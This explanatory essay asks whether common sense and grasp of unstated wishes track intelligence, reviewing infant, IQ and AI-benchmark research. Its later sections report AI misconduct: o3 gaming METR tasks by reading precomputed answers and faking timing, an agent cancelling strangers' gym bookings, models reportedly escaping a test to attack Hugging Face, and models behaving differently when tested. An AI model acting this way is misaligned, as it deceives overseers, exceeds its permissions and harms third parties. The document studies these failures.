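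György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues had found in 1995 that infants also have expectations about how an agent reaches its goal. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. When the experimenters took the barrier away, the infants looked longer at the familiar jump, which was now unnecessary, than at a straight path they had never seen. They apparently expected the circle to take the most direct route available.

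These experiments suggest that some common sense comes long before the abilities that intelligence tests measure. They don't prove that the knowledge is innate, because four-month-olds have already had time to watch things fall and bump into each other. This early common sense is also very limited. For example, a machine that stopped emissions by removing people would not violate an infant's expectation that agents take the direct route.

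### Whether infants prefer helpers

Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2007 that infants also judge how agents treat each other. Infants watched a shape with eyes struggle up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 12 of 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger test in 37 laboratories and included 567 infants in the final analysis. About 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition where the characters pushed an object without eyes, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from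 chance. *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) clarified one analysis and left the conclusions unchanged.

Some evidence for the preference remains. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used a different story, in which a puppet loses its ball and other puppets either return it or take it away. Eleven-month-olds looked more at puppets that always helped than at puppets that never did. When puppets acted out of character once in five times, only one of the planned analyses showed a preference for the more helpful puppet if the odd act came last, and none did if it came first. Woo and colleagues also report that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, still find an overall preference for helpers when they include studies that failed to find one.

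Most likely, the preference exists but is much weaker than it looked in 2007, or depends on how researchers present the story. The ManyBabies result doesn't count against the studies of goals, because an infant could know who helped and still have no preference between the two characters.

### Toddlers who help without being asked

Toddlers' own helping is easier to interpret than their preferences. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 children aged 18 months using ten situations in which a man they had just met had trouble with something. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each situation had a similar-looking control version without a problem, such as the man throwing the marker on the floor on purpose. Each child saw five situations with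 a problem and five without.

In six of the ten situations, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. They handed him the marker if he had dropped it, but not if he had thrown it away. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, and nobody rewarded or praised them. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helping happened before the man looked at them or said anything.

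This is very close to the ability at issue in the climate case. The children worked out an unstated wish from what someone was doing and acted on it. Warneken and Tomasello point out that this requires both understanding the other person's goal and being motivated to help.

Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young chimpanzees that humans had raised. All three fetched objects that their caretaker was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello think the chimpanzees were willing to help but couldn't tell what the human needed, since an outstretched arm is easier to interpret than a closed cabinet. They admit that the children may also have been keener to help. A failure to help, including the children's failures in four of the situations, doesn't by itself show whether willingness or understanding was missing.

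In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello changed some children's motivation by giving them a material reward for helping. These children later helped less than children who had received praise or nothing. They presumably still understood what it means when someone reaches for something, so the reward probably affected whether they acted on that understanding.

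### General and practical intelligence

Intelligence tests include tasks as different as defining words, continuing patterns and repeating digits backwards, but people who do well at one tend to do well at the others. Psychologists summarise this tendency as a single statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. A test's *g* loading is its correlation with this factor. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test 0.7, and they have nothing else in common, people's scores on the two will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Gottfredson (2003) explains that we can also use loadings to compare how much tasks demand of *g*.

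Because *g* describes differences between people, it can't measure knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that a ball will stop at a shelf. So only the parts of common sense that vary between people could rise with measured intelligence.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg thinks that practical intelligence, which helps people understand their surroundings and adapt to them, is an important part of intelligence that varies separately from *g*. As Riot IQ's *Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence* explains, his theory also includes creativity and analytical intelligence, which is roughly *g*. Sternberg and his collaborators measure practical intelligence mainly through tacit knowledge, the subject of a report for the US Army, *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*, by Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002). Tacit knowledge is what people learn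 from experience without being taught, such as how to handle a difficult boss. A typical test describes a situation at work and asks people to rate several ways of responding.

Practical knowledge also depends on where people live. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko and colleagues studied Yup'ik teenagers in Alaska. Those from villages did better on questions about local life, such as hunting and the weather, while those from a larger town did better on conventional tests. The researchers accept that conventional tests predict performance to some degree, and they don't want to replace them.

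Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, disputed the evidence for a separate practical intelligence. She argued that the theory's two main propositions are plausible only if one ignores a lot of contrary evidence, and that its six main empirical claims rest mostly on an "illusion of evidence" that selective reporting made more convincing. Riot IQ, which sells an intelligence test and so has a stake in the question, adds that reanalyses of Sternberg's data often find *g* and no distinct practical factor. It also repeats Gottfredson's objection that the theory contradicts itself by treating practical intelligence as both specific to each context and useful across contexts.

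Sternberg could reply that the knowledge is specific to a context while the ability to acquire it is general. That removes the contradiction, but a general ability to learn from experience sounds a lot like *g*. So Gottfredson seems to have the better case against a second general ability. But even if she is right, a highly intelligent visitor to a Yup'ik village would still have to learn which ice is safe to walk on.

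### Errors that clever people also make

Keith Stanovich and Richard West approached the matter from the other side by asking whether higher scorers avoid well-known errors of reasoning. In seven studies, Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many of these errors had no correlation with cognitive ability. A further experiment found others that did. The examples in this table illustrate some of each:

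| Error | Example | Did people with higher ability avoid it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive | No |
| Framing effect | Preferring beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat" | No |
| Myside bias | Judging an argument by whether it supports one's own opinion | No |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | Yes |
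| Probability matching | Guessing "red" 70% of the time when 70% of the cards are red, instead of every time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting "living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things" as valid logic | Yes |

If red comes up 70% of the time, someone who matches that probability by guessing "red" 70% of the time is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while someone who always guesses "red" is right 70% of the time.

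BPS's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that framing and several other effects are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. Someone who sees only the "75% lean" label has no reason to suspect that the wording matters. Intelligent people may be able to avoid the error, but they don't do so unless something prompts them to.

These results don't show that intelligence and good judgement are unrelated. Many of the participants were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, which makes correlations smaller. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) points out that tests of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning.

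The studies are also only indirect evidence about common sense, and in belief bias common sense causes the error. People accept the argument about roses because they know that roses are living things. To judge the logic correctly, they have to set that knowledge aside, which people with higher ability do better.

Myside bias is more relevant to interpreting a request, because it concerns how well people can set aside their own point of view. According to BPS, students with higher IQs are no less likely to process information egocentrically. Higher intelligence therefore doesn't seem to make students fairer to views they don't share.

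### Reading people's eyes

The Eyes Test measures more directly how well people read others. Participants look at 36 photographs of the area around someone's eyes and, for each one, choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

*Eyes and IQ*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues, combined 77 results from 3,583 participants and found a weak positive correlation of 0.24 between the Eyes Test and intelligence. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average intelligence also score above average on the Eyes Test, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

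The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, because unreliable tests make correlations look smaller. *Mentalising Moderates the Link between Autism Traits and Current Gender Dysphoric Features* reports that when people take the Eyes Test twice, their scores correlate at just over 0.6 in most studies. If we assume a reliability of 0.6 for the Eyes Test and 0.9 for the intelligence tests, the corrected correlation is 0.24 / √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.33.

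Part of the correlation might, however, come from vocabulary, since participants have to know words like "despondent". *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* (Peterson and Miller, 2012) found that verbal IQ helped to explain the scores of 42 college students, but skill at recognising faces did not. Vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation, because non-verbal intelligence mattered as much as verbal intelligence in the meta-analysis.

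It is less clear how well the Eyes Test represents theory of mind as a whole. *Mentalising Moderates the Link* reports that scores correlate with those on other tests of theory of mind even after allowing for IQ. But *A Further Look at Reading the Mind in the Eyes-Child Version* (Rosso and Riolfo, 2020) cites recent studies in which different tests of reading emotions did not correlate with each other. Recognising a worried look is also only a small part of working out what someone has left unsaid.

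### How much common sense people share

In all these studies, the researchers assumed they knew the sensible answer. Whiting and Watts (2024) avoided this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They collected 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as obvious, from people they asked directly, databases of common sense for AI, news articles, campaign emails and proverbs. They then recruited 2,046 people online, gave each person 50 claims at random, and asked whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

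Whiting and Watts gave each claim a score between 0 and 1, which they call its commonsensicality:

m = √(c × a), where c = 2 × |p − ½|

- p is the share of people who agree with the claim.
- c is the consensus. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, whether yes or no, and 0 if they split evenly.
- a is the awareness, the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) later gave language models the same questions. Their paper, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, illustrates the calculation with the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of 22 people, 19 agreed, so the consensus is 2 × (0.86 − 0.5), or about 0.73. Twenty-one of them correctly predicted that most people would agree, so the awareness is 0.95, and the claim's score is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty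 percent of success is showing up", so its consensus is 0.14.

Claims that people rated as facts scored about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than claims they rated as opinions. Claims about the physical world also scored higher than claims about social life. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the participants in half and scored every claim separately in each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. Some of that disagreement is noise, because an average of only 23 people rated each claim.

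People also received scores based on how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view. Whiting told Magubane (2024) that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference, but that people who were better at understanding others' thoughts scored higher. *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu's (2024) summary of the study, lists critical reasoning as another trait that mattered. Like the Eyes Test, then, this study gives some support to a link between common sense and reasoning ability, although the participants didn't take a full intelligence test. Scoring people by agreement also means that an expert who knows a popular belief is false loses points for saying so.

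Whiting and Watts also estimated how much common sense whole groups share. They trained a statistical model to predict each participant's answers to the claims they hadn't seen, then looked for groups of people who gave the same answers to the same claims. Liu reports that in a sample of 50 claims, only about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. These figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

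The standard for matching is very strict, so this result doesn't prove that common sense hardly exists. If 90% of people give the majority answer to each of 25 claims, and their answers to different claims are independent, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, give the majority answer to all 25. People can therefore agree on nearly every claim and still rarely give identical answers to the whole list. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, matching also required the same prediction about other people, which makes it harder still. The 50 claims were also chosen to include some that people disagree about.

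Interpreting the climate instruction depends on knowing which claims people share. Hardly anyone disputes that people want to go on living. Whether to build nuclear power stations or eat less meat is a matter of opinion, and the study gives a listener much less reason to assume that the speaker agrees with most people on such questions.

### From people to machines

In the studies of adults, some kinds of common sense rise with measured intelligence, though mostly only slightly. We can't infer from such a correlation, whether weak or strong, how much common sense a machine far more intelligent than us would have, because a correlation between people depends on what they already have in common. For example, people who run fast can usually climb stairs as well because they use the same legs for both, but a car is faster than any runner and can't climb stairs.

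The participants in these studies all had human brains and bodies, grew up among other people, and had felt hunger, pain and fear themselves. To work out what someone wants, they can start from what they would want. A language model has none of this background, but it has read far more than any person could, so it might understand people better or worse than the human correlations suggest. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim of building human-like machines as resting on an implicit assumption that human intelligence is the "real" form of intelligence. That assumption can lead people to treat a pattern found in humans as a law about intelligence.

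The infant studies have a similar limit. If evolution gave infants a head start in understanding objects and goals, that explains where some of our common sense comes from, but a machine might get it another way. And if infants have this common sense before they can reason well, then it doesn't take much general intelligence. That leaves open whether enough general intelligence would produce common sense in a machine that started without it.

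People who understand others well don't always help them, as Davis's skilled manipulator illustrates, so toddlers who help must also want to help. Warneken (2009) reports that children help with problems like the dropped marker from at least 14 months of age. If the wish to help is part of human nature, parents can build on it, but AI developers can't assume that their system already has it.

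## Tests of common sense and of unstated wishes in AI systems

Researchers have tested AI systems for common sense since the 2010s, mostly with short written questions. Language models now answer most of the older questions correctly, and the debate is now about what a correct answer shows. A system can answer correctly for reasons unrelated to common sense, and a system that has the relevant knowledge doesn't always use it.

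### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In his 1972 thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd considered a sentence in which city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". He compared it with the same sentence using "advocated" instead of "feared". The word "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to rely on knowing how people behave. Councilmen who fear violence have a reason to refuse a permit, but advocating violence would be a strange reason for them to refuse one.

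In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs as a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped create the test, explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* how it worked and why they no longer think it tests common sense. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right half the time, because the answer changes between the two sentences while the nouns stay in the same order. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve from which words often occur together. For example, they wouldn't allow "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" appear together in many texts.

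In a 2016 competition, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, a language model had solved 90.1% of a standard set of 273 pronoun problems. People have scored between 86.5% and 96% on various sets of this kind. Developers trained the successful programs first on large amounts of text, then on similar pronoun problems.

Some researchers had predicted that this would prove little. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that came close to human performance.

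Kocijan and colleagues conclude that a good score is weak evidence of common sense. The test didn't require programs to explain their answers, and programs that chose the right noun were apparently poor at recognising the right explanation. The sentences also leave out whole areas of everyday knowledge, such as knitting and farming. Machine translation programs did badly when they had to solve the same problem in order to translate a sentence. To translate "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" into German, a program has to work out that "it" is the rake, because the German words for "shovel" and "rake" have different genders.

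But the scores rule out the simplest tricks. If a program gets 90% of the individual sentences right, it must get both sentences right in at least about 80% of the pairs, since each mistake affects only one pair. So it must be responding to the word that changed. It might still be using patterns in text too subtle for the designers to notice, and Kocijan and colleagues admit that they never defined exactly when word patterns are enough to solve a pair. Their evidence about explanations also comes from very old models.

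### Trick questions

Later tests use questions that are easy for people but have misleading details. One of the best known is SimpleBench, created by Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained. The test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some of them trick questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%.

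Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning. When SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* first appeared, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. SimpleBench later listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4% and now lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, still slightly below the human average. But Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human average.

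These two models may not be better than people at such questions. It is safer to say that the best models are now about as good as people on this test. The nine people answered only 25 questions each, so chance alone could have moved their average by about 5 points in either direction, and nine volunteers may not be typical. In *Simple Bench*, an early description of the test, Philip wrote that English speakers, including smart high-school students, could score over 90%.

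The standard prompt also helps the models. It includes the statement that they "always pick the most realistic answer", a hint that some of the options may be unrealistic. Someone asking an assistant for advice wouldn't normally add such a hint.

Models may also answer test questions correctly because they saw the answers during training. In IBM's *Beyond the leaderboard*, a researcher complains that we often don't know whether this has happened. Philip kept the SimpleBench questions private to prevent it. That makes memorisation much less likely, but testing a model over the internet still means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

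### Walk or drive

In February 2026 a much shorter test spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models on behalf of Opper, a company that connects customers to AI models. On the first try, 42 wrongly said to walk. Wunderlich then asked each model ten times. Five were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

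Even some of the right answers were poor evidence of common sense. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. When Wunderlich asked it ten more times, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

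Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, only 71.5% gave the right answer, which was to drive. Some probably clicked without reading, but random clicking alone would explain this result only if 57% of participants had clicked that way. It seems more likely that the short distance also misled quite a few people.

Later results are better but still not good. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by Horrocks, reports 21 failures (41%) in 51 runs of a similar question on 3 May 2026, through the ordinary chat interfaces of many models. *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models by Opper, recorded 22 answers of "walk" and 12 of "drive". The first test had a failure rate of 79%, but each test used a different set of models, so the figures don't show how quickly models improved. Horrocks's test also predates GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of autumn 2026, which may do much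 better. Because the question became famous, newer models may answer correctly only because the answer was in their training data.

The wording around the question matters a great deal. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions:

| What Jo added to the question | Said to drive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
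| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering | 85% |
| That instruction and the facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these | 100% |

The model used the fact that a car has to be at the car wash when it had to state the task first, so it evidently contained that information already. Telling it where the car was helped much less.

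This remedy was unreliable inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, the instruction produced the right answer in all 100 trials. Inside one longer prompt of the kind that companies use in their products, it worked in 6 of 20 trials, and inside another it never worked. With the first of these longer prompts, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

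### Taking the hidden condition away

A model might say "drive" because it understands the problem, or because it treats driving as usually the safer answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing the question so that the person is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card and should therefore walk. A model should switch to "walk" if it understood the original question, but not if it simply prefers driving.

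Li and colleagues first examined seven open models, for which they could measure the exact probability of each answer. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. A model that understood why the car has to be at the car wash would prefer driving at every distance. None of the seven behaved as that understanding would predict. Their preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash only made them somewhat more inclined to drive at every distance.

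Six of the seven models therefore recommended walking when the car wash was 100 metres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but mostly because its general tendency to recommend walking was weak. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking only slightly.

They then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, each with two possible actions. The two versions differed by only a word or so, such as "couch" and "lamp", and human raters agreed that this reversed the right answer. In one version, a hidden condition rules out the obvious action, as the car does in the original question. In the other version it doesn't. The difference between how often a model takes the hidden condition into account when it applies and how often it does so when it doesn't shows how well it tells the two apart:

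| | Acts on the condition when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth out of ten models on the paired test, but it would come first, with a perfect score, on an ordinary test that included only the first column. A model that always assumed a hidden condition would also get a perfect score in the first column, but its difference would be zero.

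The best models do about as well as the human raters. But the raters' score is probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which raters largely agreed.

In the climate case, wrongly assuming that the user objects to a harmless plan would waste some time, while failing to notice that the user objects to removing humanity would be far worse. So the models' usual mistake, inferring conditions that aren't there, is the less dangerous one. But a model that gets the right answer through general caution may not be cautious about a plan that looks unlike anything it has learned to avoid.

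The remaining failures in the first column are mostly of the car-wash type. In a separate set of questions that were not paired as carefully, 14 models averaged 61.5% when the hidden condition was that some object had to be at the destination, and between 82% and 93% for other kinds of condition, such as a shop not offering a particular service.

The prompting remedies also look weaker when tested on pairs. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's score on that separate set by 9 points, but when Li and colleagues tried it on the pairs, the model was no better at telling the two members of a pair apart. Only one of their twelve preplanned comparisons of this kind showed an improvement. Jo's instruction may have the same limitation, since Jo never asked about a trip for which walking was the right answer.

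### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that can't work. Examples include carrying water with a slotted spoon, using a photograph of banknotes as money, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The model should point out the problem instead of calculating an answer.

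Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. Eight models avoided it less than 30% of the time. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the worse the models did. These are some of the results:

| Model | Pointed out the problem and declined | Noticed it but went ahead | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
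| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |

GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, missed slightly fewer problems than Claude Opus 4.7 but declined only half as often. By this measure, the two models noticed problems about equally well but responded to them differently. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 went ahead 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes cases where it recognised the trap and declined straight away. With those cases included, it went ahead about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

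These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tried out the questions on an AI model, rewrote the ones it solved too easily, and kept those that fooled it. They say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are.

They also argue that the models have the common sense they need but that the way people phrase a request suppresses it. To test this, they took cases in which four of the models had identified the problem but gone ahead anyway, and asked again without the misleading task. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence about those cases, but it isn't surprising, since the models had already identified the problem once. The experiment doesn't cover the cases where a model never raised the problem, which are more common for most of the models in the table.

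A model's written reasoning sometimes shows it reaching the right answer and then abandoning it. Horrocks describes a run from April in which DeepSeek R1 reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash, then concluded that the question was a riddle and recommended walking. In May, after an update, it still treated the question as a riddle but kept the right answer.

### What people believe

The tests so far assume that the person who wrote the question knows the sensible answer. For claims on which people disagree, comparing models with many people is better. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the claims Whiting and Watts collected for their study of human common sense. When a model simulated a whole population, its pattern of agreement across the claims correlated only modestly with that of real people. Small open models did surprisingly well compared with the large commercial ones.

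In the climate case, this matters mainly when choosing between plans that nobody finds outrageous. A system that is wrong about how many people would accept such a plan could misjudge what its user takes for granted, and developers can't assume that a larger model will correct the error.

Theory-of-mind tests have a weakness similar to that of the car wash question. GPT-5 got full marks on the items that Hendrycks and colleagues used, such as the one about the shopper and the sealed can of mouldy crisps. A model might get this right by keeping track of what the shopper can see, or by having learned that characters in such puzzles usually don't know about the hidden thing. One could tell these apart using Li and colleagues' approach, by making the can transparent. The shopper would then see the mould, and a model that had only learned the usual pattern would give the wrong answer.

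### Whether common sense rises with general ability

The SimpleBench scores fit the idea that common sense rises with other abilities, which would mean that a system capable enough to be dangerous should have plenty of it. The best score roughly doubled between o1-preview and Fable 5.1, while models also became much better at mathematics, programming and the ARC puzzles. But the rise wasn't perfectly smooth, since GPT-4o scored 17.8%, below the older GPT-4 Turbo's 25.1%.

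Wu and colleagues also say that avoiding traps is closely tied to a model's general reasoning ability. They point out that the models that did best on their test are the most capable ones. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The ranking by estimated ability closely matches the ranking by score, but this isn't independent evidence, because both rankings are calculated from the same answers.

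Comparing different tests of common sense gives a less tidy picture. Four models took both the paired test and the test with impossible requests:

| Model | Difference on Li and colleagues' pairs | Traps avoided on Wu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6 points | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3 points | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 points | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0 points | 41.2% |

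The order of the models on one test is almost the reverse of their order on the other. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and questions chosen because they fooled one model may be especially hard for similar models. But the result could also reflect a difference in the skills tested, since a model could be good at one and poor at the other. In the paired test, a model chooses between two actions described in the question, one of which is right. In the other test, it has to raise a problem that nobody has mentioned, while the user is asking for something else. Instructions like "stop climate change" are more like the second test, because the user doesn't list the plans they would object to.

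Results on single questions are even more erratic. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, got the car wash question right ten times out of ten in Wunderlich's test. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right four times, and GPT-5.2 never did. Horrocks found that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed in both of its modes, while the larger Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three.

AI models may not have a general factor like the *g* that psychologists find in people. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* quotes a researcher who thinks it quite possible that the traits behind AI models' behavior are very different from ours, even where the models imitate us. If so, a test that measures common sense well in people might measure something else in a model.

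Even a strong correlation between capability and common sense among language models wouldn't show what causes it. All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and the better ones may have more common sense simply because they learned more from it. So the correlation wouldn't show that every capable system has common sense. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has no information about everyday things such as car washes.

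Keeping the training fixed and varying how much a model reasons is one way to separate the effects. In Horrocks's test, every GPT model failed with its reasoning mode off, and all but one passed with it on. Switching on this mode teaches a model nothing new from human text, so the improvement must come from better use of what it already knows. But reasoning doesn't always help. In March, one of Mistral's models failed in its "Think" mode and gave a correct though long-winded answer in its "Fast" mode.

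General reasoning ability probably helps a model apply its common sense, but the knowledge itself came from people. A system that learned without human text would have to get that knowledge another way, such as by observing people. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives a reason to expect a very general learner to do this when it has to deal with people. The tests in this section provide no evidence about this, because they include only models that learned from human text.

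### From answers to actions

Misunderstandings matter more when an AI agent acts on its own than when a system gives bad advice about a car wash. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in July 2026 that no major benchmark measures whether an AI system does what its user means. In the version of the article on Schneier on Security, they proposed a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did.

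Raghavan and Schneier quote a joke from a 1987 book that Winograd wrote with Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, can't find it, and then learns that it is in the cells of an aubergine. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that more careful wording won't prevent such misunderstandings, because nobody can list every exception.

An agent can fail by misinterpreting a request, for example by changing your phone number when you asked it to deal with spam calls. It can also fail by getting you exactly what you wanted at other people's expense, for example by posing as millions of buyers to buy a concert ticket. Schneier on Security mentions a real case of the second kind, in which an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

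Raghavan and Schneier propose a test that would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Human judges would decide whether the agent did what a reasonable person would think the request meant. Failures that would cause more harm would count more. The score would also have to reflect how much work the agent got done, since an agent that refused everything or asked endless questions would otherwise look perfect. They also want to test the same model with different tools and permissions, because these affect what it can do wrong.

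This proposal has no results yet, and it has critics. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes that intent has been neglected, arguing that people have tried to measure it since ChatGPT appeared. It also argues that the article overlooks how much authority people give agents. In one of the article's examples, the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to track down a stray scroll bar. Fable opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server. EHO Musings asks why Fable had permission to do all this, and recommends that the agent first find the cause and then propose the smallest reasonable fix for a person to approve.

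EHO Musings would therefore test whether an agent asks before it exceeds its authority. This is easier to score than whether the agent understood the user, because testers can write down the permissions in advance. But harmless decisions are hard to separate from ones that need approval, as EHO Musings acknowledges. An agent that asks about everything is useless, so a useful one needs the common sense to know which of its choices the user would care about. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that longer reasoning doesn't reliably make models ask more.

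Readers of the article raised other difficulties. One doubted that anyone could reliably seal off the test system, and pointed to OpenAI models that had broken out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Another thought that AI systems can already recognise when they are being tested, or soon will. An agent that recognised a test might avoid shortcuts only while being tested.

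Even a perfectly accurate Genie coefficient wouldn't show why an agent failed. If an agent cancels a stranger's gym reservation, it may not have realised that its user would object, or it may have known and done it anyway. Testers could find out more by describing the same plan to the model in a separate conversation and asking whether the user would approve.

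## AI systems that depart from an intent they can state

Even if the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation can say that its user would object, it may not have thought of this while booking the class, or it may have thought of it and gone ahead anyway.

### Ignorance, lapse and disregard

So a system can depart from what someone wants in three ways, which call for different evidence:

| Failure | What happens | Evidence for it |
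|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The system doesn't know what the person wants | It answers wrongly when someone describes the plan separately and asks about it |
| Lapse | It knows, but doesn't use the knowledge while acting | It answers correctly when asked separately, and a reminder just before the act stops it |
| Disregard | It uses the knowledge and acts otherwise | It carries on after a reminder, or its choices follow something else, such as a score, when the two conflict |

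Lapses also have a remedy of their own, since reminders or better habits of checking may prevent them.

None of this evidence is conclusive on its own. A reminder might stop even a system that disregards its user, because the reminder suggests that somebody is watching. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work, but models don't write down everything that affects their choices.

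Early reward hacking resulted mostly from ignorance. An AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles for points. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that its designers wanted it to race.

### METR's study of reward hacking

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave language models programming and AI research tasks that it had first tried out on people to make sure the instructions were clear (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). One task asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a program that did a calculation quickly. o3's program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

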